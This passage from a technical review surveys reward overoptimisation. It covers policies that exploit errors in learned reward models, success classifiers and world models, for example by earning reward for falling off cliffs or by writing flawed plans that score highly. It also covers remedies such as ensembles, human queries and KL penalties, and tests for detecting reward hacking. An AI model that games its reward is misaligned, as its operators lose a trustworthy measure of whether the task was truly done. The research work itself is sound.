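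They trained policies on three games with very rare rewards: Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game; Minigrid, where the player must visit objects in a grid in a given order; and Crafter, a two-dimensional version of Minecraft. Experts had broken each task into a list of written instructions. A model called Pixl2R compared the current frame with the current instruction, and the similarity served as an extra reward. The exploration bonus in the table rewards the policy for reaching unfamiliar situations, regardless of the instructions. Higher scores are better, but the scales differ between games.

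| Reward in addition to the game's own | Montezuma | Minigrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| Exploration bonus | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| Pixl2R | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| Pixl2R, binary | 0.137 | 31.2 | 10.7 |
| Pixl2R, binary with frequency discount | 0.162 | 37.5 | 8.0 |
| The same, plus exploration bonus | 0.267 | 57.7 | 11.0 |

Averaged over the games, Pixl2R scored 49% below the exploration bonus. ELLM-, a reward based on changes over a whole trajectory, scored 41% below it. In every game, both did worse than the game's own reward alone.

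The similarity between a recording and its instruction depends too much on which things appear and too little on what happens to them. It stayed high when Huang and colleagues played a recording backwards, put "do not" in front of its instruction or swapped the order of two instructions. In Montezuma's Revenge, the policy collected rewards even for falling off cliffs.

They also compared the two kinds of error using rewards based on the game's true subgoals. One version left out the reward for some subgoals. The other rewarded every subgoal but added a one-time reward of 0.1 at certain places on the map. These small false positives did more harm than the missing rewards. The errors in this test stayed in the same places, so they resemble a learned reward's errors more closely than random flipping does.

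Their theoretical argument is less convincing. It relies on a guarantee for pessimistic heuristics, those for which looking one move ahead never gives a lower value than the heuristic itself. They prove that a single overestimate can break this condition, but an underestimate can too. With γ = 0.9, suppose a heuristic correctly values a state two moves from the goal at 0.81 but gives 0 to the next state on the way. Looking one move ahead then gives 0, which is below 0.81.

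Huang and colleagues propose a binary reward as a remedy. The policy earns 1 when the similarity first passes a threshold and nothing more for that instruction. They take recordings that match their instructions and set the threshold so that, for example, 90% of them exceed it. This keeps false negatives at about 10% for similar recordings, but it does not determine the false positive rate, which depends on what the policy does.

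They therefore also reduce the reward for instructions that the model classifies as fulfilled suspiciously often. If the model classified an instruction as fulfilled in 30% of the steps during the last round of training, fulfilling it now earns 0.7 instead of 1.

The binary reward alone raised scores by an average of 36.5% across both reward models and all three games. Nearly all of that gain came from Minigrid, and the average in the other two games was under 4%. Adding the discount and the exploration bonus gave the best results in Montezuma and Minigrid. Compared with the exploration bonus alone, that combination scored 53% higher in Montezuma, only 4% higher in Minigrid and 44% lower in Crafter. These changes make a harmful reward less harmful, but the vision-language model then added much value only in Montezuma. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that games with such rare rewards may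 exaggerate the harm of false positives.

### Asking a person about the policy's own states

Another common reward for robots comes from a success classifier, a network trained on images of successes and failures to output the probability p that a new image shows a success. The reward is log p, which is close to 0 when p is near 1 and strongly negative when p is near 0.

Suppose the gripper is near the shelf in every picture of a success and far away in every picture of a failure. The classifier can then separate the pictures by the gripper's position alone. A robot that only holds the book in front of the shelf gets nearly the full reward, and the training data contains no counterexample to correct the mistake. Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019) point out in *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* that ruling this out would require negative examples from the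 entire state space, which are impractical to collect in advance.

They instead collect labels during training. At fixed intervals, the program shows a person the image of the state with the highest p since the last query and asks whether the task is complete. It then adds the answer to the training data, updates the classifier and continues training the policy.

Researchers in active learning, the study of which examples are worth labelling, often recommend labelling the cases where a classifier is least certain. Singh and colleagues found that this did not work very well, because the classifier only has to stop rewarding failures, rather than be accurate everywhere, and those failures are among the states it scores highly. In the example of the 1,000 plans, a person who checked 29 plans at random would find at least one false positive about half the time, while checking the 29 accepted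 plans would reveal all 20 false positives.

They tested this on a real robot arm that had to push a mug onto a coaster, drape a cloth over a box and put a book into an empty slot on a shelf. For each task they supplied 80 images of success. The person then answered 25 queries for the mug, 50 for the cloth and 75 for the book, which covered at most 0.4% of the states the robot visited. Training took between 90 minutes and four hours.

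They also tried automatic negatives, which treat every state that the policy visits as a failure when updating the classifier. This lowers the reward for states that the policy has learned to exploit, but it also labels real successes as failures. The table shows success over ten trials:

| Classifier | Mug | Cloth | Book |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained once, before the policy | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| With queries | 60% | 100% | 0% |
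| With automatic negatives | 0% | 100% | 60% |
| With both | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Queries alone fully repaired the reward in only one of the three tasks. They worked best combined with automatic negatives, probably because a few dozen answers cannot cover every kind of failure, and automatic negatives need more examples of success, which the queries supply. The individual percentages are less reliable than this overall result. In simulation, where Singh and colleagues ran each method five times, queries alone and automatic negatives alone each succeeded in some runs and failed in others, but the combination was much more consistent.

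### Errors in the model of the world

Many planners search with a learned world model, also called a dynamics model, and can exploit its errors even when the reward is correct. If the model wrongly predicts that a robot can cut through the corner of a wall, a planner that searches thoroughly will find this shortcut and build its plan around it. *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Arumugam, Abel and colleagues, 2018) calls this planner overfitting and shows that a planner can sometimes do better in the real environment by considering fewer policies.

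Suppose the planner may choose only from a restricted set of policies and takes the one that does best in the learned model. Its loss, compared with the best policy of all in the real environment, is then at most

(value of the best policy − value of the best allowed policy) + 2 × (largest error in the model's value for any allowed policy)

For example, suppose the best policy is worth 100, the best allowed policy is worth 95, and the model's estimate for every allowed policy is off by at most 4. The model's estimate for the best allowed policy is then at least 91. The planner's choice has an estimate at least as high, so its real value is at least 87, and the loss is at most 5 + 2 × 4 = 13. If the planner could choose any policy, the 5 would become 0. But if the estimates for some of the added policies were off by 20, the same formula would give a bound of 2 × 20 = 40. These are worst-case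 bounds, but they show why searching more policies can lead to a worse choice.

One way to restrict the policies is to shorten the planning horizon by using a lower discount factor than the real task's. A reward ten moves away keeps 90% of its value at γ = 0.99 but only 35% at γ = 0.9. Plans then depend less on distant predictions, where errors have had the most time to accumulate. A lower discount factor also reduces the number of policies that could be optimal. At γ = 0 only the immediate reward counts, so the model's predictions cannot affect the choice.

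Arumugam and colleagues tested this in small random environments with ten states and two actions, following an earlier study by Nan Jiang and colleagues. The true discount factor was 0.99, and the planner learned its model from 5 to 50 short recordings. Planning with an intermediate discount factor gave the best performance in the real environment, and the best discount factor rose as the model became more accurate. Requiring the policy to take some actions at random had almost the same effect, since such a policy cannot follow a precise route that exploits the model's errors.

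For their third method, they limited the size of the policy network in Lunar Lander, a task in which a simulated spacecraft has to land gently. They varied the network's hidden layer from 1 to 2,000 units and averaged the results over 40 runs. Performance in the learned model kept improving as the network grew, but performance in the actual simulator declined beyond about 250 units.

The benefit of a shorter horizon may not extend to goal-reaching tasks with a sparse reward. In the random environments, every action earns some reward, so a planner with a short horizon still has useful information. If the only reward is at a goal 40 moves away, a planner that looks ten moves ahead scores all its options equally. It needs a score for the intermediate states, and that score may contain errors too.

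A reward function that is perfect in the real environment can still fail on the states that a flawed model predicts. *Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model* (Talvitie, 2018) shows this with a simple video game in which a spaceship shoots at targets. A hit in the centre earns 20 points, any other hit earns 10, and each shot costs 1. The reward function recognises hits by the shape of the explosion, which is always correct in the real game. One learned model could not reproduce these shapes accurately, so the reward function missed hits in the model's predictions and planning failed.

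Talvitie ran the same actions in the game and in the model, then trained a reward model to give each predicted screen the points the game had awarded at that step. The planner did about as well with this reward model and a dynamics model trained in a similar way as it did with a perfect model.

A similar remedy worked less well in TwoRoom, perhaps because the planner there searches for low-cost action sequences. Talvitie's planner instead evaluates each move by following it with random actions, and the reward model was also trained on the results of random actions.

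### Evidence from recent systems

It is less clear how well these remedies work in current systems. The experiments with queries and restricted policies date from 2018 and 2019 and used small networks. Work on language models has concentrated on other remedies, such as KL penalties and ensembles of reward models.

VLLR, a method for training simulated household robots, has two safeguards against false positives. In *Generalizable Dense Reward for Long-Horizon Robotic Tasks* (Yong, Sheng and colleagues, 2026), a language model divides each task into subgoals and a vision-language model estimates progress on a scale from 0 to 1. The robot receives a reward only when the estimate exceeds its previous maximum. If a false peak makes the estimates 0.1, 0.1, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.2, the robot receives an undeserved reward of 0.8, and real progress then earns nothing until the estimate exceeds 0.9.

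A filter removes an estimate if it differs too much from the median of its neighbours, which is 0.15 for the estimate of 0.9. This works for isolated peaks but would not catch a steady error, which could occur if a robot kept its camera on an object that the vision-language model mistakes for the target.

The other safeguard is to use the progress reward only briefly. It applies for 200,000 steps, out of 20 or 50 million, to give PPO's value function a useful starting point. After that, the robot trains on true task success, plus a small bonus for choosing its actions confidently. The table shows how often the robot succeeded in houses that it had not trained in:

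| Task | Task success only | With progress warm-up | With confidence bonus | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch an object | 65.2% | 68.0% | 69.2% | 70.7% |
| Find an object | 85.0% | 87.1% | 86.7% | 87.6% |
| Find an object by its use | 79.7% | 89.0% | 89.7% | 90.1% |

The warm-up alone raised success by 2 to 9 percentage points, but it added no more than 1.5 points when the robot also had the confidence bonus. Yong and colleagues did not report results for using the progress reward throughout training or without the filter, so the table doesn't show whether either safeguard prevents exploitation. They say they kept the warm-up short to limit the computation needed to run the vision-language model at every step.

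Most of the improvement came from the true reward, task success. The initial policy, trained by imitation, fetched objects 14% of the time. Training on task success alone raised this to 65.2%, and the other two rewards together added 5.5 percentage points. A simulator can report task success exactly, but a robot in a real home would need a person or a sensor to report it.

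## Can a policy overfit a reward before the reward reaches its maximum?

Suppose a reward model scores plans from 0 to 1, and the average score levels off at 0.7 during training. The policy may already have overfitted the reward, because the true reward can start to fall long before the proxy reward reaches its maximum. Some proxy rewards have no maximum at all. Whether a policy can overfit before the maximum also depends on how one defines "overfit" and "maximum".

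### Three kinds of overfitting

Researchers use the word for three different failures:

| Failure | What keeps improving | What gets worse |
|---|---|---|
| The reward model fits noise in its labels | Its accuracy on the labels it trained on | Its accuracy on new labels |
| The policy exploits the reward model | The reward model's score | The true reward |
| The policy memorises its training problems | The true reward on those problems | The true reward on new problems |

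Memorisation can happen even when the reward comes from a perfect checker. In Wang and colleagues' graph experiments, further training eventually lowered accuracy on the test pairs even though the reward was exact. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, treat this kind of overfitting as a special case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Here the measure is the score on a finite set of problems, and the aim is to do well on all problems.

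Noise in the labels can lead directly to exploitation, as Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024), in *Iterative Data Smoothing*, show with a very small example. Many reward models learn from comparisons, in which a person sees two outputs and picks the better one. The usual formula for such choices, the Bradley–Terry model, gives the probability that a person prefers A to C as

1 / (1 + e^(r_C − r_A))

where r_A and r_C are the rewards of the two outputs. Suppose A has a true reward of 1, while B and C have 0. The data contains 1,000 comparisons of A with B, but only one of A with C. People prefer A 73% of the time, so there is a 27% chance that the single comparison favours C.

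If it does, the reward model can always fit the data better by raising C's score further above A's. Its loss on that comparison is 0.31 when C is ahead by 1, 0.05 when C is ahead by 3, and 0.007 when C is ahead by 5. A policy that maximises the learned reward then chooses C, whose true reward is 0.

### Four meanings of "maximum"

The maximum of a reward can mean the top of its scale, the highest average that any policy could get, the average score of correct plans, or the level where training stalls. These values can differ widely. Suppose 20% of the training problems have no solution, and the reward model gives correct plans 0.8 on average and ordinary failed plans 0.1. Suppose also that every problem has a particular kind of flawed plan that scores 0.95, more than any correct plan.

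| Meaning of "maximum" | Value |
|---|---|
| Top of the scale | 1.00 |
| Highest average that any policy could get | 0.95 |
| Average score of correct plans | 0.80 |
| Level where training stalls | 0.70 |

Two different policies could average a reward of 0.70 here. One solves every solvable problem, which is 80% of the total, and writes the flawed plan for about a quarter of the unsolvable ones. The other solves nothing, but writes the flawed plan for 71% of all problems and ordinary failures for the rest. A planner that solved every solvable problem and never wrote the flawed plan would average only 0.66.

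Scores learned from comparisons have no maximum and no natural zero. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) points out that adding the same constant to the scores of all responses to a prompt leaves every preference probability unchanged. A score of 3 is therefore meaningful only in comparison with other scores.

### Why training stalls below the top

Two causes of a stall in the example are unsolvable problems and a badly calibrated reward model that gives correct plans 0.8 instead of 1.

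Weak exploration can also keep the reward below its maximum. If a policy solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, a GRPO group of three plans contains a success only 0.3% of the time, so training may stall even though a much better plan exists. A flawed plan that the policy writes once in ten attempts appears in 27% of groups. If the reward model scores that plan highly, training will reinforce it long before the policy samples a correct one.

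A KL penalty stops training where a further gain in reward no longer outweighs the penalty for moving farther from the initial policy. This is why a strong penalty left some invalid choices in the earlier example. The penalty also keeps the reward below its maximum when the reward model favours a flawed plan, but by then the policy may already choose that plan much more often than it did initially.

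Reward terms can also conflict. Suppose a plan with n moves gets 1 − n/10, plus 1 if it reaches the goal. The nominal maximum is 2, but the sample Blocksworld problem needs three moves, so no plan that solves it can get more than 1.7. For a problem that needs 12 moves, a plan that reaches the goal gets at most 0.8, while an empty plan gets 1. A policy trained on such problems would learn to output empty plans, and its reward would plateau at half the nominal maximum.

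A policy may have overfitted a reward even if the reward is below its maximum. A reward that has stopped rising only shows that the training algorithm has stopped finding behaviour with a higher score.

### The true reward rises, then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured how the true reward changes as optimisation continues. Human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" reward instead. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, which they used to train and validate proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and recorded both rewards.

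They measured the amount of optimisation by d, the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy. For best-of-n, the divergence depends only on n:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

(Logarithms here are natural. Eisenstein and colleagues give the formula as an upper bound.) The gold reward, set to 0 for the initial policy, closely followed

R = d(α − βd)

where α and β depend on the reward model. The slope of this curve is α − 2βd, so the gold reward peaks at d = α/(2β). With α = 1 and β = 0.2, chosen here only for illustration, the peak is at d = 2.5, which corresponds to a KL divergence of 6.25 and an n of about 1,400:

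| Candidates (n) | d | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 1.16 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.58 | 1.02 |

The proxy reward keeps rising, eventually roughly in proportion to d, though Gao and colleagues found no formula that fitted it well. The proxy reward alone doesn't show when the gold reward starts to fall. They chose the formula for the gold reward using data up to n = 1,000, and it still held when they tested it up to n = 60,000, which is better evidence for the formula than a good fit to data they had already seen.

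For reinforcement learning, the formula is

R = d(α − β log d)

which peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). The same illustrative coefficients would put the peak at about 55 instead of 2.5. The real coefficients differ between the two methods, but reinforcement learning did need a much larger KL divergence both to improve the policy and to overoptimise it. KL divergence is therefore a poor way to compare the methods. A policy can increase it by changing its wording without affecting either reward. At equal proxy reward the two methods looked more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak.

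Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models and more data raised the gold reward, but that a larger policy did not exploit the reward model more. Policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters had nearly the same gap between proxy and gold reward, and their gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence. But they compared only these two sizes, and they warn that their formulas may fail for systems that can deliberately manipulate the proxy.

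Noise alone would not make the true reward fall. Suppose the proxy reward is the true reward plus independent noise, and both the true reward and the noise are normally distributed with mean 0 and the same variance. Outputs with a proxy reward of 2 then have an average true reward of 1, and those with a proxy reward of 4 have an average of 2. The proxy overstates the true reward by more as it rises, but the average true reward rises too. For the true reward to fall, the reward model's errors must change as the policy moves away from the model's training data. For example, longer answers may be better within that data, so the reward model learns to give them higher rewards, and the policy keeps lengthening its answers after this stops helping. A policy can therefore exploit errors in the reward model well before its true reward starts to fall.

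Adding a KL penalty raised the policy's proxy reward at a given KL divergence but did not measurably improve its gold reward. The penalty only made training settle earlier, with much the same effect as early stopping. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend strongly on their training settings.

The pattern also occurs in policies trained without a separate reward model. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that direct preference optimisation, which doesn't use one, deteriorates in a similar way when the policy moves too far.

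### How much optimisation the data can support

Gao and colleagues found no equally clean formula for the effect of the amount of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. In their mathematical model, the average gain in true reward over the initial policy is at most

σ × √(2 × the smaller of K and log(1 + 2pM))

K is the KL divergence allowed, M is the number of comparisons, σ is the standard deviation of the true reward among possible responses, and p is the share of responses relevant to a given prompt.

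M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. The comparisons contain no information about any other response, so the policy can do no better than pick the best of these 2pM. The best of N draws from a normal distribution is, on average, at most σ√(2 log N) above the mean, so the limit from the data grows very slowly as comparisons are added. If p is 0.01, the limit is 2.3σ with 600 comparisons and 4.2σ with 300,000, which is less than double for 500 times as much data.

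The formula also implies that K should grow in line with log(pM). With ten times as many comparisons, the KL divergence can increase by 2.3, which for best-of-n means about ten times as many candidates.

Aouad and colleagues tested the effect of M with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. For each proxy, they found the n that gave the highest gold reward. With the smallest proxy and noise-free labels, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in this n, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M.

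The evidence for the square root is weaker. For the same proxy, log M explained 99.0%, and with noisy labels it explained slightly more than √(log M) did. The square root's advantage was statistically significant only for the larger proxies. Each prompt had 300 comparisons, so M grew with the number of prompts, from two in the smallest dataset to 1,000 in the largest. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the variety of prompts. The formula was not tested with human preferences or with policy training.

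The formula also doesn't explain why the true reward falls. It describes the best gain that the data allows, which levels off once K is large enough. The proof uses an ideal proxy, better calibrated than real reward models, that equals the average true reward given the data. Optimising this proxy never lowers the true reward on average.

### What happens when training meets a constraint

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, offer a geometric explanation of the turn. To see how it works, imagine a warehouse robot with a shift of 60 minutes. Delivering a parcel takes two minutes and scanning one takes one minute. The true reward is the number of deliveries, but the proxy reward counts deliveries and scans equally. The robot starts out idle, and training always changes its behaviour in the direction that raises the proxy fastest:

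| Stage of training | Deliveries (true reward) | Scans | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shift becomes full | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Later | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| End | 0 | 60 | 60 |

While the robot has idle time, deliveries and scans rise together. Once the shift is full, the proxy can rise only if the robot gives up one delivery to make time for two scans. The true reward therefore turns down when the proxy is at two-thirds of its maximum. (The best policy would make 30 deliveries and no scans, for a proxy reward of only 30.)

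A policy's behaviour can be written as an occupancy measure, which lists how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later actions discounted. The return is the sum of these frequencies, each multiplied by the reward for that action in that state. The possible occupancy measures form a solid with flat faces, and each reward function corresponds to a direction in the same space.

If the true and proxy directions are less than 90° apart, following the proxy through the interior raises both rewards. At a face, training can't continue in the same direction, so it moves along the face in whatever direction still raises the proxy, which may lower the true reward. In the robot example, the two rewards are 45° apart and the face is the limit on time. With other rewards, the true reward may not start to fall until a later face, or may never fall.

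Karwowski and colleagues tested how often the true reward rises and then falls during optimisation of a proxy. They used small artificial environments, including grids, trees and environments with random transitions, and paired randomly generated true rewards with proxies at various distances from them. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 cases. That percentage depends on the environments and rewards they chose, so it is weak evidence of how often a language model would overoptimise.

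Their explanation leads to a rule for stopping early. Training should stop when

(gain in proxy reward) / (distance moved) < sin θ × (length of the proxy's reward vector)

where the distance is between successive occupancy measures and θ is an upper bound on the angle between the two rewards. For the robot, the proxy's vector is (1, 1), with a length of 1.41. Before the shift is full, the proxy gains 1.41 per unit of distance. Afterwards, giving up one delivery for two scans gains 1 over a distance of √5, or 0.45 per unit. If θ is 45°, the threshold is 1.41 × 0.71 = 1, and training correctly stops when the shift is full.

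If someone wrongly assumes that the angle is at most 10°, the threshold is only 0.25, and training continues until the robot makes no deliveries. The rule therefore depends on an accurate bound on the angle, and estimating that bound requires some knowledge of the true reward. The rule also requires the occupancy measures, which take a lot of computation to estimate in large environments.

With a correct bound, the rule prevented the fall in every experiment, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The rule stops as soon as any true reward within the permitted angle could start to fall, even if the actual one would have kept rising. The loss was smaller when the two rewards were close together.

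### An accurate reward model can still give a bad policy

Even one rare error in a reward model can make a policy that maximises the learned reward fail every time. Suppose a reward model correctly gives 1 to every plan that reaches the goal and 0 to every failed plan, except for one kind of failed plan that it scores 1.1. If the initial policy writes this kind of plan once in 10,000 attempts, the reward model's average error is about 0.0001. Yet the policy that maximises the learned reward writes only this kind of plan, so it never reaches the goal. Its regret, the true reward it loses compared with the best policy, is as large as possible. Making the flawed plan even rarer under the initial policy would reduce the average error but not this regret.

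A KL penalty helps in this example only if it is strong enough. If half of the initial policy's plans are correct, the flawed plan's final share is about 3% with a penalty weight of 0.02, but about 81% with a weight of 0.01.

Eisenstein and colleagues found a less extreme version of this problem in real reward models. For each of three tasks and three model sizes, they trained 25 reward models that differed only in random seed. Their accuracy on test data was nearly the same, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points. But on two of the tasks, when two reward models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 responses, they chose different ones more than half the time. Reinforcement learning against one of the models increased the disagreement.

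Test error is still somewhat useful. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that reward models with the same validation loss hold up about equally well under optimisation, whether they reached that loss through more data or a larger model. But their proxies all learned from the same gold model, and an average trend does not guarantee that any particular reward model is safe to optimise.

### Ensembles of reward models

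If reward models make different mistakes, combining several should make them harder to exploit. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds and compared three ways of combining their scores: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance.

For example, suppose four models score a flawed plan 0.5 and the fifth scores it 2, while all five score a good plan 0.75. The flawed plan has the higher mean, 0.8. But its lowest score is 0.5, and its mean minus half the variance is 0.62, so both of these methods rank the good plan higher.

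In best-of-n with up to 12,500 candidates, Coste and colleagues saw no overoptimisation with either cautious method. When they reversed 25% of the labels, optimising the ensemble's mean reward did lead to overoptimisation. The final gold reward was up to about 30% higher with ensembles than with single reward models when the labels were clean, and up to about 75% higher when they were noisy.

In reinforcement learning with PPO, the cautious methods reduced overoptimisation but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 to these methods prevented it over the 3,000 training steps, with no notable loss of performance. With a single reward model, preventing overoptimisation required a weight of 0.2, which made the final policy significantly worse.

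Eisenstein and colleagues are less optimistic. Instead of labels from a gold model, they used existing human preference data for two of their three tasks. They also compared ensembles whose members shared their pretraining with ensembles whose members came from separate pretraining runs. On a summarisation task, a larger reward model judged how often the best-of-n summary beat one from the initial policy:

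| Reward | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|
| Single reward model | 85.3% |
| Ensemble with shared pretraining | 87.3% |
| Ensemble with separate pretraining | 90.0% |

Ensembles give a modest improvement, but they fail when all their members make the same mistake. After reinforcement learning against an ensemble, about half of an assistant's answers contained lists, compared with 8% of the answers in the preference data. Summaries became twice as long. When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries became short and left out numbers, which is an easy way to avoid factual errors. All the members gave these outputs high scores, so disagreement between them could not reveal the problem.

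Pretraining each reward model separately also takes a lot of compute. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes alternatives that need less, such as attaching several small output layers to one shared network or averaging the parameters of several reward models. But the members then have more in common, so they may share more errors.

### Softer labels and fresh labels

Zhu and colleagues try to prevent the reward model from fitting noise in the first place. After each pass through the data, their method moves every label part of the way towards the reward model's own prediction:

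new label = (1 − β) × old label + β × predicted probability

The language-model experiments used β = 0.7. Suppose a single comparison favours C over A, so its label is 1, but the reward model has hardly learned from it and still predicts 0.5. The label becomes 0.65 after one pass and about 0.55 after two, so training on it soon stops widening the gap between the two scores. When the data contains many comparisons of the same kind, the reward model learns from them before their labels change much.

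The experiments used reward models of 125 million to 3 billion parameters, and a 6-billion-parameter model supplied the true reward. Ordinary training began to overfit after one or two passes over the data, while the loss with softened labels kept falling until it levelled off. Policies trained against the ordinary reward models began to lose true reward within a few thousand steps, but the true reward continued to grow when the labels were softened.

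The method still depends on when training stops. Zhu and colleagues prove that, in a simplified version with two options, training can settle only where both options have the same score and the label is 0.5. If training ran forever, the reward model would lose even preferences that the data supports well. In practice, they return to the best checkpoint after each pass. Softening labels also doesn't correct errors that the labels share, such as a consistent preference for long answers.

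Fresh labels can correct such errors if the people or programs providing them judge the new outputs correctly. The queries in the robot experiments of Singh, Yang and colleagues are based on this idea. Gao and colleagues use their formula for reinforcement learning to estimate that dividing training into k equal stages, with a newly trained reward model for each, would add βd log k to the final true reward. Each doubling of the number of stages would therefore add about 0.69βd. They did not test this estimate, which assumes that α and β stay the same in every stage.

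## How does one test whether a policy has overfitted a reward that stays below its maximum?

A policy's reward can level off below its maximum because the policy already plans about as well as it can, or because it has settled on flawed plans that score too highly. The reward curve can look the same in both cases, and the training loss is not much better for telling them apart. *EvalStop* (2026) considers platforms for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains language models with a reward model learned from people's preferences. In its tests, a rule that stopped training when the loss levelled off caught only 38.3% of the runs that were exploiting their reward model. It also stopped 24.7% of the healthy runs, because the loss levelled off at about the same point in both kinds of run.

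Telling the two cases apart takes another measurement. In planning, a checker can supply it, which makes eight tests possible:

| Test | Sign of overfitting | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Score correct plans | The policy earns as much as correct plans do, but often fails | Reasoning |
| Follow reward and success during training | Reward rises while success stalls or falls | Experiments with language models and small environments |
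| Try new problems | Success falls by more than the difficulty explains | Planning experiments |
| Use a second reward model | Only the first model's score rises | Experiments with language models |
| Compare plans with equal scores | The trained policy's plans succeed less often | Reasoning and a related experiment |
| Optimise harder | Reward rises but success doesn't | Experiments with language models |
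| Move the goal | The policy still heads for the old goal | Experiments with video games |
| Read the high-scoring failures | Many of them share a flaw | Reasoning and a related robot experiment |

Most of the language-model experiments used a larger reward model in place of the true reward. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) notes that nearly all earlier studies of overoptimisation did this, because human evaluation is expensive and too slow to keep up with training. The language-model experiments also used general instructions instead of planning problems, so they are only indirect evidence that these tests work for planning.

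### Score correct plans

An exact planner produces a correct plan for each problem, and the reward model scores it. The average score is roughly the reward a policy would get if it solved every problem. If correct plans average 0.72, a policy at 0.70 can gain little by planning better. If they average 0.95, something other than the reward model, such as weak exploration, is keeping the policy at 0.70.

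It helps to score failed plans too, taken from the initial policy before it could adapt to the reward model. Suppose these average 0.30. A policy that solves a share s of the problems, and otherwise fails in the ordinary way, should then average

0.72s + 0.30(1 − s)

An average reward of 0.70 corresponds to a success rate of 95%. If the checker shows that the policy solves only 40% of problems, its failed plans must average (0.70 − 0.40 × 0.72)/0.60, or 0.69. That is almost as high as the 0.72 that correct plans average, so the policy has probably learned to write failed plans that the reward model scores too highly.

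The planner's plans may be an unfair standard, though, because a reward model trained on a language model's wordy plans might give a terse, perfect plan a low score just for looking unfamiliar. Adding some valid plans that the policy wrote guards against this. Averages can also hide individual problems on which a failed plan outscores the correct one, so it helps to count those problems.

### Follow reward and success during training

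Most training programs save checkpoints, which can all be run on the same problems to plot proxy reward and checked success over training. In a healthy run the two curves rise and level off together, but in an overoptimised run the proxy reward keeps rising while checked success stalls or falls, as happened in the experiments of Gao and colleagues.

Karwowski and colleagues measure how far the true reward falls from its peak. They scale it so that the worst policy scores 0 and the best scores 1, then subtract its highest value during optimisation from its final value. If the true reward peaks at 0.68 and ends at 0.55, the result is −0.13.

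The highest success rate measured during training is partly due to luck. Suppose 20 checkpoints all have a true success rate of 50%, and each is tested on a different set of 200 problems. The best of them will appear to solve about 57% on average, so the last checkpoint will seem about seven points worse even though the policy hasn't declined. Using the same problems for every checkpoint reduces this effect, and retesting the best checkpoint on new problems corrects for it.

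The curves can also miss exploitation that begins while the policy is still improving, because both curves then rise. Only the formula above would show that the reward is rising faster than the success rate can explain. One run is also not enough to judge a training method. In coding tasks, *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) found that repeated runs with the same settings began to exploit the reward at different times, and that the initial rate of exploitation did not determine when exploitation became dominant.

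*Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) automates a comparison of this kind. One of its six detectors raises an alarm when the correlation between proxy and true reward, over a window of 50 time steps, falls more than 0.5 below its expected value. Experts labelled 2,156 episodes from games, simulated robots and other environments. Together, the detectors found 81.7% of the episodes with reward hacking, and 78.4% of their alarms were correct. The researchers chose the thresholds by cross-validation on the same episodes, so the detectors may do worse elsewhere.

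### Try new problems

A policy that has memorised its training problems passes both of the tests so far, since its plans for those problems are correct. To detect memorisation, one can test the policy on new problems of the same size, then on larger problems, and finally on new domains. The planners that Belcamino and colleagues trained solved most new problems in familiar domains but none in unfamiliar ones.

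The test problems must differ from the training problems in more than the names of their objects. Blocksworld with three blocks has 13 states, which give 156 pairs of different start and goal states, but only 26 distinct problems if one ignores the names of the blocks. A random split would therefore put renamed copies of many training problems into the test set, and removing exact duplicates would not catch them. With ten blocks, such copies are much less likely.

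Larger problems are harder, so some drop in success rate is normal. The initial policy can serve as a reference. If its success rate falls from 50% on small problems to 40% on large ones, while the trained policy's falls from 95% to 45%, the benefit of training shrinks from 45 percentage points to five.

This test must measure verified success as well as reward, because a policy that exploits the reward model may do so equally well on new problems, keeping its reward just as high.

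### Use a second reward model

A second reward model can help detect overfitting if its errors differ from those of the first. It should be trained on separate data, ideally starting from a different pretrained model, and should not be used to train the policy. If the policy's score rises on the first model but not on the second, the policy is probably exploiting errors that only the first model makes.

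The two scores must be on the same scale. Gao and colleagues shift every reward model's scores so that the initial policy averages 0. For a planner, one can rescale the second model's scores so that correct plans have the same average under both models, and so do ordinary failed plans.

Coste and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter reward model to score policies trained against much smaller ones, and its scores clearly showed overoptimisation. But the smaller models had been trained on its labels, so its scores were the true reward by definition. An ordinary second model has errors too, and it may share some of them with the first, as the members of Eisenstein and colleagues' ensembles did. A difference between the two models' scores is therefore good evidence of exploitation, but agreement is only weak evidence against it.

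### Four policies with the same reward

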